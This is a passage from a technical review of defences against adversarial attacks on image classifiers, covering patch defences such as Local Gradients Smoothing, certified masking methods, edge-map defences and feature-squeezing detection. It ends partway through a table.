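LGS did less well in another oblivious test. *Jujutsu* (2021) reports that a ResNet-50 reached 53.86% accuracy on ImageNet with the original cutoff and λ = 2.3, when patches covered 5–7% of the image. The network's accuracy on clean images was 74.17%.

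### Two adaptive tests with opposite results

Naseer and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack using BPDA on 1,000 images, with patches covering 2% of each. In their version of BPDA, they ignored the filter when computing the loss gradient. The attack succeeded on 88% of images when no filter was used, 83% with bit-depth reduction, 75% with the median filter, 73.3% with JPEG, 25.6% with digital watermarking and 18% with LGS.

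"Local Gradients Smoothing: Defense against Localized Adversarial Attacks" argues that LGS resists BPDA because it pushes the patch's pixels close to zero. The attacker can change only the pixels inside the patch, and LGS removes most of the effect of those changes.

But ignoring a filter in the backward pass works only if its output closely resembles its input. This is roughly true of JPEG or a median filter, but clearly not of LGS, which turns a rough patch nearly black. If the attacker brightens the earlier example's pixel from 0.80 to 0.81, g rises from 0.40 to 0.41 and the filter's output falls from 0.064 to 0.046. An attacker who ignores the filter expects the output to rise by 0.01, so the computed step goes in the wrong direction. The attack also has no gradient pushing it towards a smoother patch, which would escape the darkening. Its low success rate may therefore be due to a poor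 search rather than a lack of patches that work.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, ran a better test by keeping the darkening step in the backward pass, so the loss gradient accounted for how each pixel's roughness affects the filter's output. The division into blocks and the cutoff have no useful derivative, but the derivative of the multiplication by 1 − λg was enough for the attack to work. They attacked the same network as Naseer and colleagues, using an iterated version of FGSM, and restricted patches to the corners of the image.

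For digital watermarking, they used BPDA, treating the filter as if it left the image unchanged. The table gives ImageNet accuracy by patch size in pixels.

| Defence and attack | 42 × 42 | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, oblivious | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS, adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking, oblivious | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking, adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

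The 14% here is accuracy, whereas Naseer and colleagues' 18% is the attacker's success rate. If any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, the classifier was wrong on 86% of images here and 18% in Naseer and colleagues' test, with patches of the same size. The high figures for the oblivious attack show that Chiang and colleagues had set up the defence properly, so the drop in accuracy must come from the attack.

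The defence also failed on smaller images, where the attacker could put the patch anywhere. On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 patch reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.4%. LGS raised this to 22.1% under the oblivious attack but only 0.5% under the adaptive one. On MNIST with a 2 × 2 patch, LGS made the classifier easier to fool, as accuracy was 80.1% without it and 60.7% with it under the adaptive attack.

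Some later comparisons still relied on BPDA and made LGS look much stronger. *DIFFender* (2023) reports 50.4% and 55.5% accuracy for LGS under two BPDA patch attacks on Inception v3, counting only images the network classified correctly without a patch. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023), BPDA lowered LGS's accuracy by only about seven percentage points. Given the results of Chiang and colleagues, both papers probably overestimate LGS's robustness.

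### Smooth patches and rough objects

LGS relies on patches being rougher than the rest of the image, but a patch doesn't have to be rough to fool a classifier. The filter rescales every gradient by the largest one in the image. If the largest is a jump from black to white, neighbouring pixels in a patch can differ by about 25 grey levels on average before a block reaches the cutoff of 0.1. The attacker can guarantee a jump this large by placing one black pixel beside a white one inside the patch, which makes the rest of the patch count as smoother.

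Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found that attackers can get past LGS fairly easily by adding a term to their loss that rewards smooth patches. They compared eleven defences for object detectors, which are networks that locate and name the objects in a scene, against patches meant to hide people. They mainly measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both how many people the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct.

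Against oblivious attacks, LGS raised average precision from 30.74 to 71.58, not far below the best defence at 76.53. It also removed printed patches from photographs taken at various distances and angles. LGS might therefore still benefit a system that faces only ready-made patches. However, its worst result for any combination of detector and attack was 29.55, so even attackers who ignore the defence sometimes succeed.

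Natural-looking patches, such as ones resembling a dog or a cartoon, are also hard to defend against. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high frequencies between these patches and noisier ones, which counts against the common explanation that natural-looking patches are hard to stop because they contain less fine detail. They concluded that most defences miss these patches because they look different overall from typical patches. The experiment covered six other defences but not LGS, so it doesn't show how well LGS copes with natural-looking patches.

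The filter can also misidentify ordinary objects, such as printed text, as patches. A single letter stroke has two edges, so a high-contrast stroke that crosses a whole block marks about 30 of its 225 pixels. The block's average is then 0.13, above the cutoff, and the filter darkens the area around the stroke's edges. *Gradient Difference based approach for Text Localization in Compressed domain* (2015) uses large local differences in image gradients to find text in video frames. Leaves, fur or woven cloth could also trigger the filter.

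Faces may have this problem too. In *DIFFender*'s tests, LGS reduced a face-recognition network's accuracy on clean images from 100% to 60.9%, a far greater loss than on ImageNet, though it improved accuracy under two patch attacks, from 56.3% to 71.9% and from 42.8% to 53.5%.

A higher cutoff would spare more text and texture but let rougher patches through. Chiang and colleagues add that LGS is very sensitive to its settings and that Naseer and colleagues gave no method for choosing them. Chiang's group had to find settings for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by trial and error.

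### Defences with a guarantee

Researchers began looking for certified defences because LGS and digital watermarking had failed, according to *PatchCleanser* (2021). A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever its content or position. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with such a proof. Unlike accuracy under a particular attack, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a better attack can't reduce it.

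Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches. For a given patch position, it allows each pixel inside the patch to take any value from 0 to 1 and keeps every other pixel unchanged. It then computes, layer by layer, the range of values that each of the network's outputs could take.

For example, suppose the correct class's score exceeds a rival class's by 0.9 + 0.5a − 0.7b, where a and b are the two pixels in the patch, each between 0 and 1. The margin is smallest when a = 0 and b = 1, where it is still 0.2, so no patch in that position can make the network choose the rival class. The defender repeats the check for every rival class and every position. In a deep network, the computed ranges of possible values widen at each layer, so the check often can't rule out a successful patch even when none exists.

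This method certified 91.6% of MNIST digits against 2 × 2 patches. On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, the best network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of only 47.8%. Chiang and colleagues didn't expect the method to scale to ImageNet.

PatchCleanser works with any classifier and scales to ImageNet. It covers parts of the image with square masks, placed so that at least one would completely hide any patch of the stated size. It certifies an image if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

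If an attacker adds a patch to such an image, the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label, and adding any second mask leaves that label unchanged. If another mask gives a wrong label, adding the mask that hides the patch corrects it. PatchCleanser compares the labels under single masks and, if they disagree, accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask. If no minority label does, it returns the majority label. It therefore always returns the correct label for a certified image.

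*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PatchCleanser's best results on ImageNet with a vision transformer as 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy, for patches covering 2% of the image. It reports 75.5% certified accuracy for its own method, which uses one round of masks and a vote. However, its theorems prove that a fixed number k of the masks hide each possible patch, but not that the vote then gives the correct label. The voting rule looks for a class with exactly k votes. If one extra masked copy also gets the correct label, that class has k + 1 votes, and the rule falls back on the majority, which may be wrong. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is therefore the safer figure.

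Smoothed-ViT and similar certified defences, which take a vote over partial views of an image, tend to lose more clean accuracy. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on ImageNet with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. A leading method based on partial views had 71.4% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, had 81.4% and 53.4%.

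Zhou and colleagues also point out a limit of masking certificates. The proof starts from a clean image, but a photograph given to a system in use may already contain a patch. If the patch has changed the classifier's answer, hiding it changes the answer back, so the answers disagree and the image can't be certified. MRCert addresses this by using up to four masks at once. Among images on which a 32-pixel patch had fooled the classifier, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8%, compared with none for PatchCURE. The tradeoff was lower certified accuracy on clean images, at 39.5%.

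Certified defences can look worse than LGS in oblivious tests, where the attack ignores the defence. In one such test, with one patch per image and the YOLOv3 detector, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 78.37 for LGS and 69.16 for ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detection. The comparison did not measure the benefit of ObjectSeeker's guarantee, which depends on strict assumptions about the number and size of the patches.

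Masking also needs a classifier that can recognise a partly hidden object. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, its certified accuracy was 1.7% for a small network and 4.8% for a ResNet-50. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Training the networks on masked signs raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

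## Is a classifier safer if it sees edges instead of pixels?

Some defences turn the image into an edge map, which marks only the places where the image gradient is large, meaning that neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Local Gradients Smoothing, by contrast, darkens those places. The edge-based defences classify the map instead of the image or alongside it. The rationale is that people recognise objects largely by shape while convolutional networks rely more on texture, and a small perturbation alters texture far more than outlines.

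Edge maps remove many perturbations, but they also remove much of the information a classifier needs to recognise photographs. The defence's most impressive results come from tests against attacks that were not designed to account for the edge detector.

### From pixels to edges

The Sobel filter estimates the image gradient from a 3 × 3 window. It multiplies the nine intensities by one grid of weights to measure the change from top to bottom, and by another to measure the change from left to right:

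| Top to bottom | | | Left to right | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the two sums are G₁ and G₂, the gradient magnitude is

G = √(G₁² + G₂²)

In a flat region the positive and negative weights cancel, so G is 0. At a straight horizontal or vertical edge where the intensity jumps by h grey levels, G is 4h.

Differencing also amplifies noise. The absolute weights in each grid add up to 8. If an attacker can change each pixel of a flat region by 8 grey levels, raising the three pixels in the top row and lowering the three in the bottom row increases the response from 0 to 8 × 8 = 64. The middle row doesn't affect this sum, so the attacker can use its two outer pixels to add a response of 32 in the other direction, which brings G to about 72. If the signs of the changes were random, the response in one direction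 would typically be about 28.

The filter amplifies real edges too, so a response of 64 is less alarming than it sounds. By making one side 8 grey levels brighter and the other 8 levels darker, the attacker creates an edge of 16 levels, and a real edge of that size produces the same response.

The Canny edge detector turns such responses into a clean black-and-white drawing:

1. Blur the image slightly to reduce noise.
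2. Compute the gradient's magnitude and direction at each pixel, usually with Sobel filters.
3. Thin the edges by keeping a pixel only if its magnitude is the largest along the direction of the gradient.
4. Apply two thresholds. Pixels above the higher one are strong, pixels between the two are weak, and the rest disappear.
5. Keep a weak pixel only if it connects to a strong one, directly or through other weak pixels.

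With Canny thresholds of 100 and 200, and ignoring the blur, a straight edge needs a jump of 25 grey levels to count as weak and 50 to count as strong. The attacker's gradient of 72 is below both thresholds, so Canny removes the perturbation from the flat region. With a budget of about 25 grey levels, however, the same pattern reaches a gradient of 200, and the attacker can create false edges there.

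Real edges are easier to manipulate. As with thresholded pixels, their vulnerability depends on their distance from the cutoff. With a budget of 8, the attacker can raise or lower the jump across an edge by up to 16 grey levels, so any edge with a jump between 34 and 66 can end up on either side of the higher threshold. The last step can magnify the damage because, if a long weak line depends on a single strong pixel, weakening that pixel deletes the whole line.

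### Edge maps as the classifier's input

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested edge maps on ten datasets, mostly with the Canny detector. The simplest version of the defence trains an ordinary classifier on edge maps of clean images. The table compares it with a classifier trained on pixels, under a 40-step L∞ PGD attack. Perturbation budgets are in grey levels.

| Dataset and input | Clean | Budget 8 | Budget 32 | Budget 64 |
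|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels | 97.3% | 94.4% | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| MNIST, edges | 96.4% | 96.1% | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 88.7% | 1.8% | 0.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, edges | 49.0% | 25.9% | 25.3% | – |

The edge classifier lost almost no accuracy on digits. On CIFAR-10, it misclassified about half of the clean images, even though Borji had enlarged them to 64 × 64 pixels to make edge detection easier. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 53.1% to 13.6%. Borji suggests that cluttered backgrounds cause these errors, since an edge detector outlines everything in the scene.

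The protection comes from the edge detector, not the classifier behind it. When the attacker could add grey noise directly to the finished edge map, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 7.1% with a perturbation budget of 8 and to 0% with a budget of 32.

Borji's main method keeps the pixels and adds the edge map as an extra channel, so a colour image has four numbers per pixel instead of three. It trains the network on attacked images and computes a fresh edge map from each image before classifying it. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under the same attack, with a separate network for each budget:

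| Adversarially trained network | Clean, trained for 8 | Attacked, 8 | Clean, trained for 32 | Attacked, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 80.7% | 45.0% | 31.6% | 5.6% |
| Pixels and edges, attacker's edge channel kept | 83.4% | 15.5% | 77.6% | 0.6% |
| Pixels and edges, edge channel recomputed | 83.4% | 66.1% | 77.6% | 39.2% |

Recomputing the edges appears to raise accuracy under attack from 45.0% to 66.1% without lowering accuracy on clean images. Borji compares the edge channel to a checksum, which the network learns to rely on when the other channels are misleading.

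Borji also tried a method without adversarial training, in which a generative network redraws a full image from the edge map and a classifier labels the redrawn image. This worked about as well as an ordinary classifier on clean MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images and much better on attacked ones. On CIFAR-10 the redrawn images were poor, which lowered clean accuracy.

### Did the attacks reach the edge detector?

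The last two rows of the table show why the 66.1% is hard to trust. The attack changed all four channels together, and the defence then discarded the changes to the fourth, the edge channel. The attacker had chosen the colour changes to work alongside those edge changes. An attacker who knew that the system recomputes the edges would look for colour changes that work on their own.

Some of Borji's other results also suggest that the attacks searched poorly for perturbations. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 64, the direct attack left the network with 69.0% accuracy, while perturbations computed on a substitute network cut it to 50.4%. A white-box attacker can also use a substitute, so the direct attack missed perturbations it could have found. On a dataset of cats and dogs, a network trained for a budget of 32 scored 81.7% on clean images and 97.2% on attacked ones. A competent attack can't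 raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. The perturbations in this test probably revealed the correct label.

Borji reports that the network also kept 94.5% accuracy on MNIST under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. This attack starts from an image that the system already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. If it were run against the whole system, it would therefore always end with a misclassified image, although the change might be large. The high accuracy implies that Borji ran it against the network without recomputing the edges.

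Two further experiments took edge detection into account, but neither differentiated through Canny. Like a threshold, Canny has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so Borji used smooth stand-ins. The first was HED, a neural network that detects edges. Borji trained a classifier on HED's edge maps of images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked HED and the classifier together with a budget of 8. Borji then passed the attacked images through Canny and a classifier trained on Canny edges.

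| System | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HED and its classifier (attacked directly) | 79.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Canny and its classifier (same attacked images) | 76.7% | 54.2% | 54.8% |

In the second experiment, Borji trained a small network to imitate the Canny edge detector on MNIST. Attacks on the imitation again succeeded, but most of the resulting images failed to fool the classifier that used the real detector's output.

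These transfer attacks are weaker than BPDA, which would have used the real Canny edge map at every step. They still lowered the Canny system's accuracy by about 22 percentage points.

The gains also nearly disappear on CIFAR-10 when Borji adds edges to other methods of adversarial training. Under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8, the accuracy of a fast method rose from 38.1% to an average of 41.6% with edges, but the three runs with edges varied widely, at 26.5%, 65.6% and 32.6%. A steadier method went from 44.9% to 45.2%. Edges helped more on MNIST, where accuracy under 50-step PGD with a budget of 0.3 rose from 87.7% to 98.6%.

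In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness Under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, Sun and colleagues (2021) designed Robust Canny, a variant of the Canny edge detector, because perturbations affect the original. Their EdgeNetRob classifies the resulting edges directly, while EdgeGANRob first uses a generative network to fill in texture between them. EdgeNetRob made classifiers more robust in several attack settings but less accurate on clean images. EdgeGANRob recovered some of the clean accuracy and kept the robustness. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), describes the loss of clean accuracy from this approach as significant.

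More recent work still uses shape as a defence. *ShapePuri* (2026) adds shape information to attacked images with signed distance functions, which give each point's distance from a boundary, with a sign that shows whether the point is inside or outside.

### Edge maps of medical scans

Edge maps might work better for medical images than for photographs, because medical images have plainer backgrounds and fewer classes. In *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained six networks to detect tumours in brain scans and to sort 1,823 chest X-rays into normal, viral and COVID cases. They trained each network once on the original images and once on Canny edge maps, with thresholds of 100 and 200, and attacked it with FGSM. The perturbation budget for the brain scans was 0.015, or about 4 grey levels.

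The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for five of the networks.

| Network | Brain scans, pixels | Brain scans, edges | X-rays, pixels | X-rays, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 97% → 56% | 95% → 86% | 92% → 68% | 94% → 91% |
| ResNet-50 | 79% → 67% | 82% → 66% | 75% → 30% | 87% → 82% |
| VGG16 | 85% → 22% | 77% → 73% | 89% → 12% | 86% → 72% |
| Inception v3 | 94% → 11% | 89% → 29% | 95% → 7% | 90% → 55% |
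| DenseNet | 93% → 8% | 84% → 40% | 93% → 8% | 86% → 52% |

The networks trained on edges lost less accuracy in nearly every case, and their accuracy on clean images held up much better than on CIFAR-10. Retraining on a mixture of clean and attacked images helped both kinds of network. It raised the small network's accuracy under attack from 56% to 74% with pixels and from 86% to 91% with edges.

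Kansana and colleagues appear to have added the noise to the edge maps after running Canny, so the attack did not use gradients through the detector, and its noise never passed through the detector. A Canny map contains only 0s and 1s, and noise of 0.015 turns these into values such as 0.015 and 0.985. A real system would never give its classifier such values, because an attacker who alters the scan can only make edge pixels appear or disappear. The experiment therefore measures how well networks tolerate faint grey noise on an edge map, not whether the edge map stays intact when the scan is attacked.

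In one study, brain scans were attacked with a budget of 0.04, or about 10 grey levels. The noise was almost invisible in the scans but clearly visible in their Canny edge maps. A budget of 10 grey levels isn't enough to reach even Canny's lower threshold in a perfectly flat region, but tissue has texture, so the attacker can add to existing gradients.

### Edges as a guide for smoothing

A defender can also use edges without giving them to the classifier. *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Jalalpour and Feng, 2021) uses a Canny edge map to decide how strongly to blur each part of a photograph. Regions with few edges get a wide Gaussian blur, up to 9 × 9 pixels, and regions with many edges get a narrow one. The detector sets its two thresholds separately for each image. The method then reduces the image to 128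 colours with K-means, which groups similar colours and replaces each group with its average.

The tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, attacked with DeepFool and an iterated version of FGSM. The attacks targeted only the network, so they didn't differentiate through the edge detector or any other part of the filter. The table gives accuracy after filtering.

| Filter | Inception v3, DeepFool | Inception v3, iterated FGSM | ResNet-50, DeepFool | ResNet-50, iterated FGSM |
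|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 73.3% | 12.7% | 77.9% | 5.4% |
| Median, 3 × 3 | 79.2% | 22.1% | 80.5% | 19.4% |
| JPEG | 88.5% | 35.8% | 91.4% | 38.0% |
| Gaussian blur, 5 × 5 | 88.3% | 76.5% | 88.7% | 77.2% |
| Uniform blur, then 128 colours | 90.9% | 87.0% | 84.7% | 80.1% |
| Canny-guided blur, then 128 colours | 94.1% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 81.9% |

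Plain Gaussian blur accounts for most of the improvement over the unfiltered image. The colour reduction shown here uses a faster variant of K-means, and letting the edges guide the blur added 1.5 to 5.6 percentage points. With the slower variant, the guided blur did 4 to 13 points worse than a uniform one. Wang, Jalalpour and Feng attribute this to the wide blurs, which destroy detail that K-means needs to choose good colours.

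Without colour reduction, the guided blur also needed different settings for different attacks. A setting that kept faint edges worked best against DeepFool, while one that ignored them worked best against iterated FGSM, so a defender would have to know which attack to expect to choose between them.

### Attacks aimed at edges

Some edge detectors use a neural network instead of fixed rules, and these are as open to attack as classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) attacked one such detector, HED, on 200 photographs in which people had marked the boundaries. They measured the result with the F-score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when the detector misses edges or marks false ones.

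Their most effective attack was designed to make the detector output the correct map with edge and non-edge pixels swapped. It reduced the F-score from 0.775 to 0.445 with a budget of 4 grey levels and to 0.312 with a budget of 16. The attacks seldom removed sharp, high-contrast edges. They were more effective against edges that a detector can recognise only from the wider scene, such as the line between a mountain and the sky. Canny doesn't use that context, so these results don't apply directly to it.

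The perturbations also fooled ImageNet classifiers, although Cosgrove and Yuille had computed them without using any classifier. An attack designed to make HED detect edges everywhere, with a budget of 16, cut VGG16's accuracy from 71.3% to 14.3%. HED is built from VGG16, which may explain part of the drop, but ResNet-50's accuracy also fell, from 75.6% to 35.0%. When Cosgrove and Yuille shuffled the pixels of a similar perturbation, ResNet-50 still scored 71.4%, so the damage depended on the pattern of the noise and not just the amount.

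Training a network to rely on shape gave mixed protection. Cosgrove and Yuille tested a ResNet-50 also trained on images with altered textures. It scored 48.8% under the attack that adds edges everywhere, compared with 35.0% for the ordinary network. Under an attack that made HED's edge map as wrong as possible, it scored 41.0%, compared with 46.2% for the ordinary network.

The attack didn't transfer in the opposite direction, since perturbations computed against a ResNet-18 classifier left HED's F-score unchanged. This supports the observation behind edge-based defences that ordinary attacks on classifiers leave most edges in place. It also means that testing a defence with such attacks is a poor measure of how well it resists an attacker who targets the edges.

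A fixed edge filter can be used to attack a classifier. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) noticed that maps of the pixels a classifier relies on often look like edge maps, and that under some conditions such maps equal the gradient an attacker would follow. They therefore added a multiple of an image's Sobel response to the image, or subtracted it, without using the network. Subtracting, which darkens the image along its edges, worked slightly better and made each of the three networks they tested misclassify some of the photographs.

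However, the Sobel pattern had no consistent advantage over random noise of the same overall strength, which fooled VGG-13 more often, ResNet-50 equally often and Inception v3 slightly less often. The changes were also large, typically about 25 grey levels per pixel in the main comparison, where the Sobel attack fooled VGG-13 on 27% of images.

Optimising the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter for each colour channel on 100 training images raised that to 56% at the same strength. One of the resulting filters, scaled so its largest weight has size 1, gives the centre pixel a weight of −1, each of its four side neighbours about 0.8 and each corner about −0.5. It resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, another classic edge filter. Its weights nearly cancel, so it barely alters flat regions and mainly changes edges and fine texture. Filters optimised for one network also worked on the others. The attack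 shows that classifiers depend on detail around edges, but Warnecke and Rieck didn't test it against classifiers that receive edge maps.

### Training the network to attend to edges

The most convincing evidence that edges help comes from a method that doesn't filter the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, started from the observation that robust networks are most sensitive to pixels near edges. They measured this sensitivity with the class gradient, ∇ₓf_t(x), which is the derivative of the score for class t with respect to each pixel. Its size tended to be larger at edges in an adversarially trained network (a correlation of +0.56) and smaller there in an ordinary one (−0.45).

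To find out whether this pattern causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they trained a network to have it. During training they computed the edge strength of each clean image,

E(x) = G₁² + G₂²

and rewarded the network for a high cosine similarity between ∇ₓf_t(x) and E(x). Cosine similarity is highest when two maps are proportional to each other, so it controls where the gradient is large relative to other places but not how large it is overall. The network never saw an attacked image.

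They tested a vision transformer on ImageNet using AutoAttack, a standard collection of white-box and black-box attacks, with an L∞ budget of 4 grey levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Class gradients aligned with edges | 76.8% | 35.0% |
| Small loss gradients | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 56.2% |

Aligning the gradients gave 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with a similar drop in clean accuracy. Penalising large loss gradients, with no reference to edges, gave 92%, so using edges can improve robustness but is not the best known way to do it.

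The details of the alignment matter a lot. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues aligned the loss gradient instead of the class gradient, training didn't converge. When they aligned only the absolute size of the class gradient, training converged but the network wasn't robust, because the gradient could match the edges in size while its sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. The version that worked prevents these flips because E(x) is never negative. Part of the benefit may therefore come from smoothing the gradient rather than from placing it on edges.

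The main weakness of edge maps as a defence is that an edge detector in front of a classifier hides the loss gradient, as a threshold does. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues avoid this by using edges only during training. The trained network receives ordinary pixels, so the attacker can differentiate through the entire system. The 35.0% is lower than many of the figures for edge-map classifiers, but it comes from a much harder test.

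## Can comparing predictions before and after filtering reveal an attack?

A filter can help detect an attack even when it doesn't restore the right label. If filtering changes the classifier's prediction a lot on attacked images and only a little on clean ones, a defender can treat a large change as a sign of an attack and reject the image. Xu and colleagues designed feature squeezing mainly to detect attacks in this way. After detecting an attack, a drone could return to base, for example, or an online service could block the client that sent the image.

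The detector caught most oblivious attacks. It was much weaker when attackers pushed an image well past the class boundary, which they can do without knowing that the detector exists.

### From two predictions to an alarm

The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each filtered version. If p is the list of class probabilities for the original and qᵢ is the list after filter i, the score is

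score = max over i of Σ |p_c − qᵢ,c|, summed over the classes c

The score is the L1 distance between the predictions before and after filtering, using whichever filter changes the prediction most. It ranges from 0, when no filter changes the prediction, to 2, when the classifier assigns all probability to one class before filtering and to another class afterwards. Half the score is the amount of probability that moves between classes.

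Suppose a classifier has three classes (cat, dog and bird) and the detector uses rounding and a median filter. All three images below show a cat.

| Image | Original | Rounded | Median-filtered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Attacked | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Attacked more strongly | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.78, 0.02 | 0.40 |

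On the second image, rounding gives a distance of 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, but the median filter gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50, and the detector uses the larger distance as its score. On the third image, the classifier still predicts "dog" after both filters. The predictions agree, so the score is almost as low as for the clean image.

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed level. Xu and colleagues set this level so that no more than 5% of a sample of clean images exceeded it. They needed no attacked images to do this. The levels were 0.0029 for MNIST, 1.1402 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2128 for ImageNet. Filtering hardly affects predictions on clean digits, so even a tiny change is suspicious. On photographs, more than half the probability has to move between classes to raise an alarm. If filtering changes an unsure prediction from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.6, 0.4, 0), the label changes but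 the score is only 0.4, which is too low to raise an alarm on photographs.

A filter that disrupts clean images too much is useless for detection. Rounding CIFAR-10 images to one bit raised the alarm threshold to 1.9997, and the detector then caught 1.3% of attacks.

### Detection rates against oblivious attacks

Xu and colleagues reused the images from their eleven oblivious attacks. They set the alarm level on half of the data and measured detection on the other half, so each rate below comes from at most about 50 images. The MNIST detector combined thresholding with a 2 × 2 median filter. The other two detectors combined five-bit rounding, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means. Paired figures are for the next-class and least-likely targets.

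| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |
| All successful attacks | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
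| False alarms on clean images | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

Combining filters helped because different filters catch different attacks. On MNIST, thresholding alone detected about 56% of the Carlini–Wagner L0 images, and adding the median filter raised this to over 90%. But Xu and colleagues chose each combination by its results on these same attacks, so the overall detection rates are probably somewhat too high.

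The detector also flagged 20–25% of the attacked images that had failed to fool the classifier. This could help an online service notice an attacker who is still searching for an image that works.

If attacks are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 images are attacks. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the detector would catch about 85 of them and raise about 4,900 false alarms. Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 78.75% and 61.88% of successful attacks. They chose those rates to match MagNet, a detector that uses a trained network as its filter, which caught more attacks on MNIST (95.61%) but fewer on CIFAR-10 (50.46%).

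### Why cruder perturbations escape

The CIFAR-10 detector missed about four in five images made with FGSM, the oldest and simplest of these attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM evade detection because they make larger changes than the newer attacks, while the filters are suited to removing small ones. The score measures only how much the predictions before and after filtering differ. If enough of the perturbation survives filtering, the classifier gives the same wrong answer both times and the score stays low.

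The size of the changes could explain the FGSM result. On CIFAR-10, FGSM's changes had an average L2 norm of 0.86, compared with 0.29 and 0.36 for the two Carlini–Wagner L2 attacks. But size doesn't explain the BIM result, because BIM made smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attacks. As with rounding, BIM may escape detection because it keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

An independent test of oblivious attacks also found that detection falls as an attack grows stronger. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) compared feature squeezing with seven other detectors on the same attacks. On MNIST, feature squeezing detected 94.61% of attacked images on average, with 5.27% false alarms. Its detection rate against BIM fell from 99.2% to 89.7% as the allowed perturbation rose from 32 to 80 grey levels. Against L2-bounded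 PGD, it fell from 98.1% to 85.6% as the bound rose from 1 to 2. On CIFAR-10, it detected only 29–35% of FGSM images.

### The dispute over adaptive attacks

To escape the detector, an attacker needs an image that the classifier misclassifies in the same way before and after filtering. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) searched for such images with a version of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. They ran two copies of the classifier, one on the image and one on its median-filtered version, and followed the loss gradients of both. Rounding provides no useful gradient, so they left it out of this step but included it when computing the detector's score. They started the search several times from random points and kept only images that scored below the alarm level.

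They first attacked each filter separately, and succeeded on every image at every setting in the table below, which gives the average L2 norm of the changes they needed.

| System under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.38 | 0.214 |
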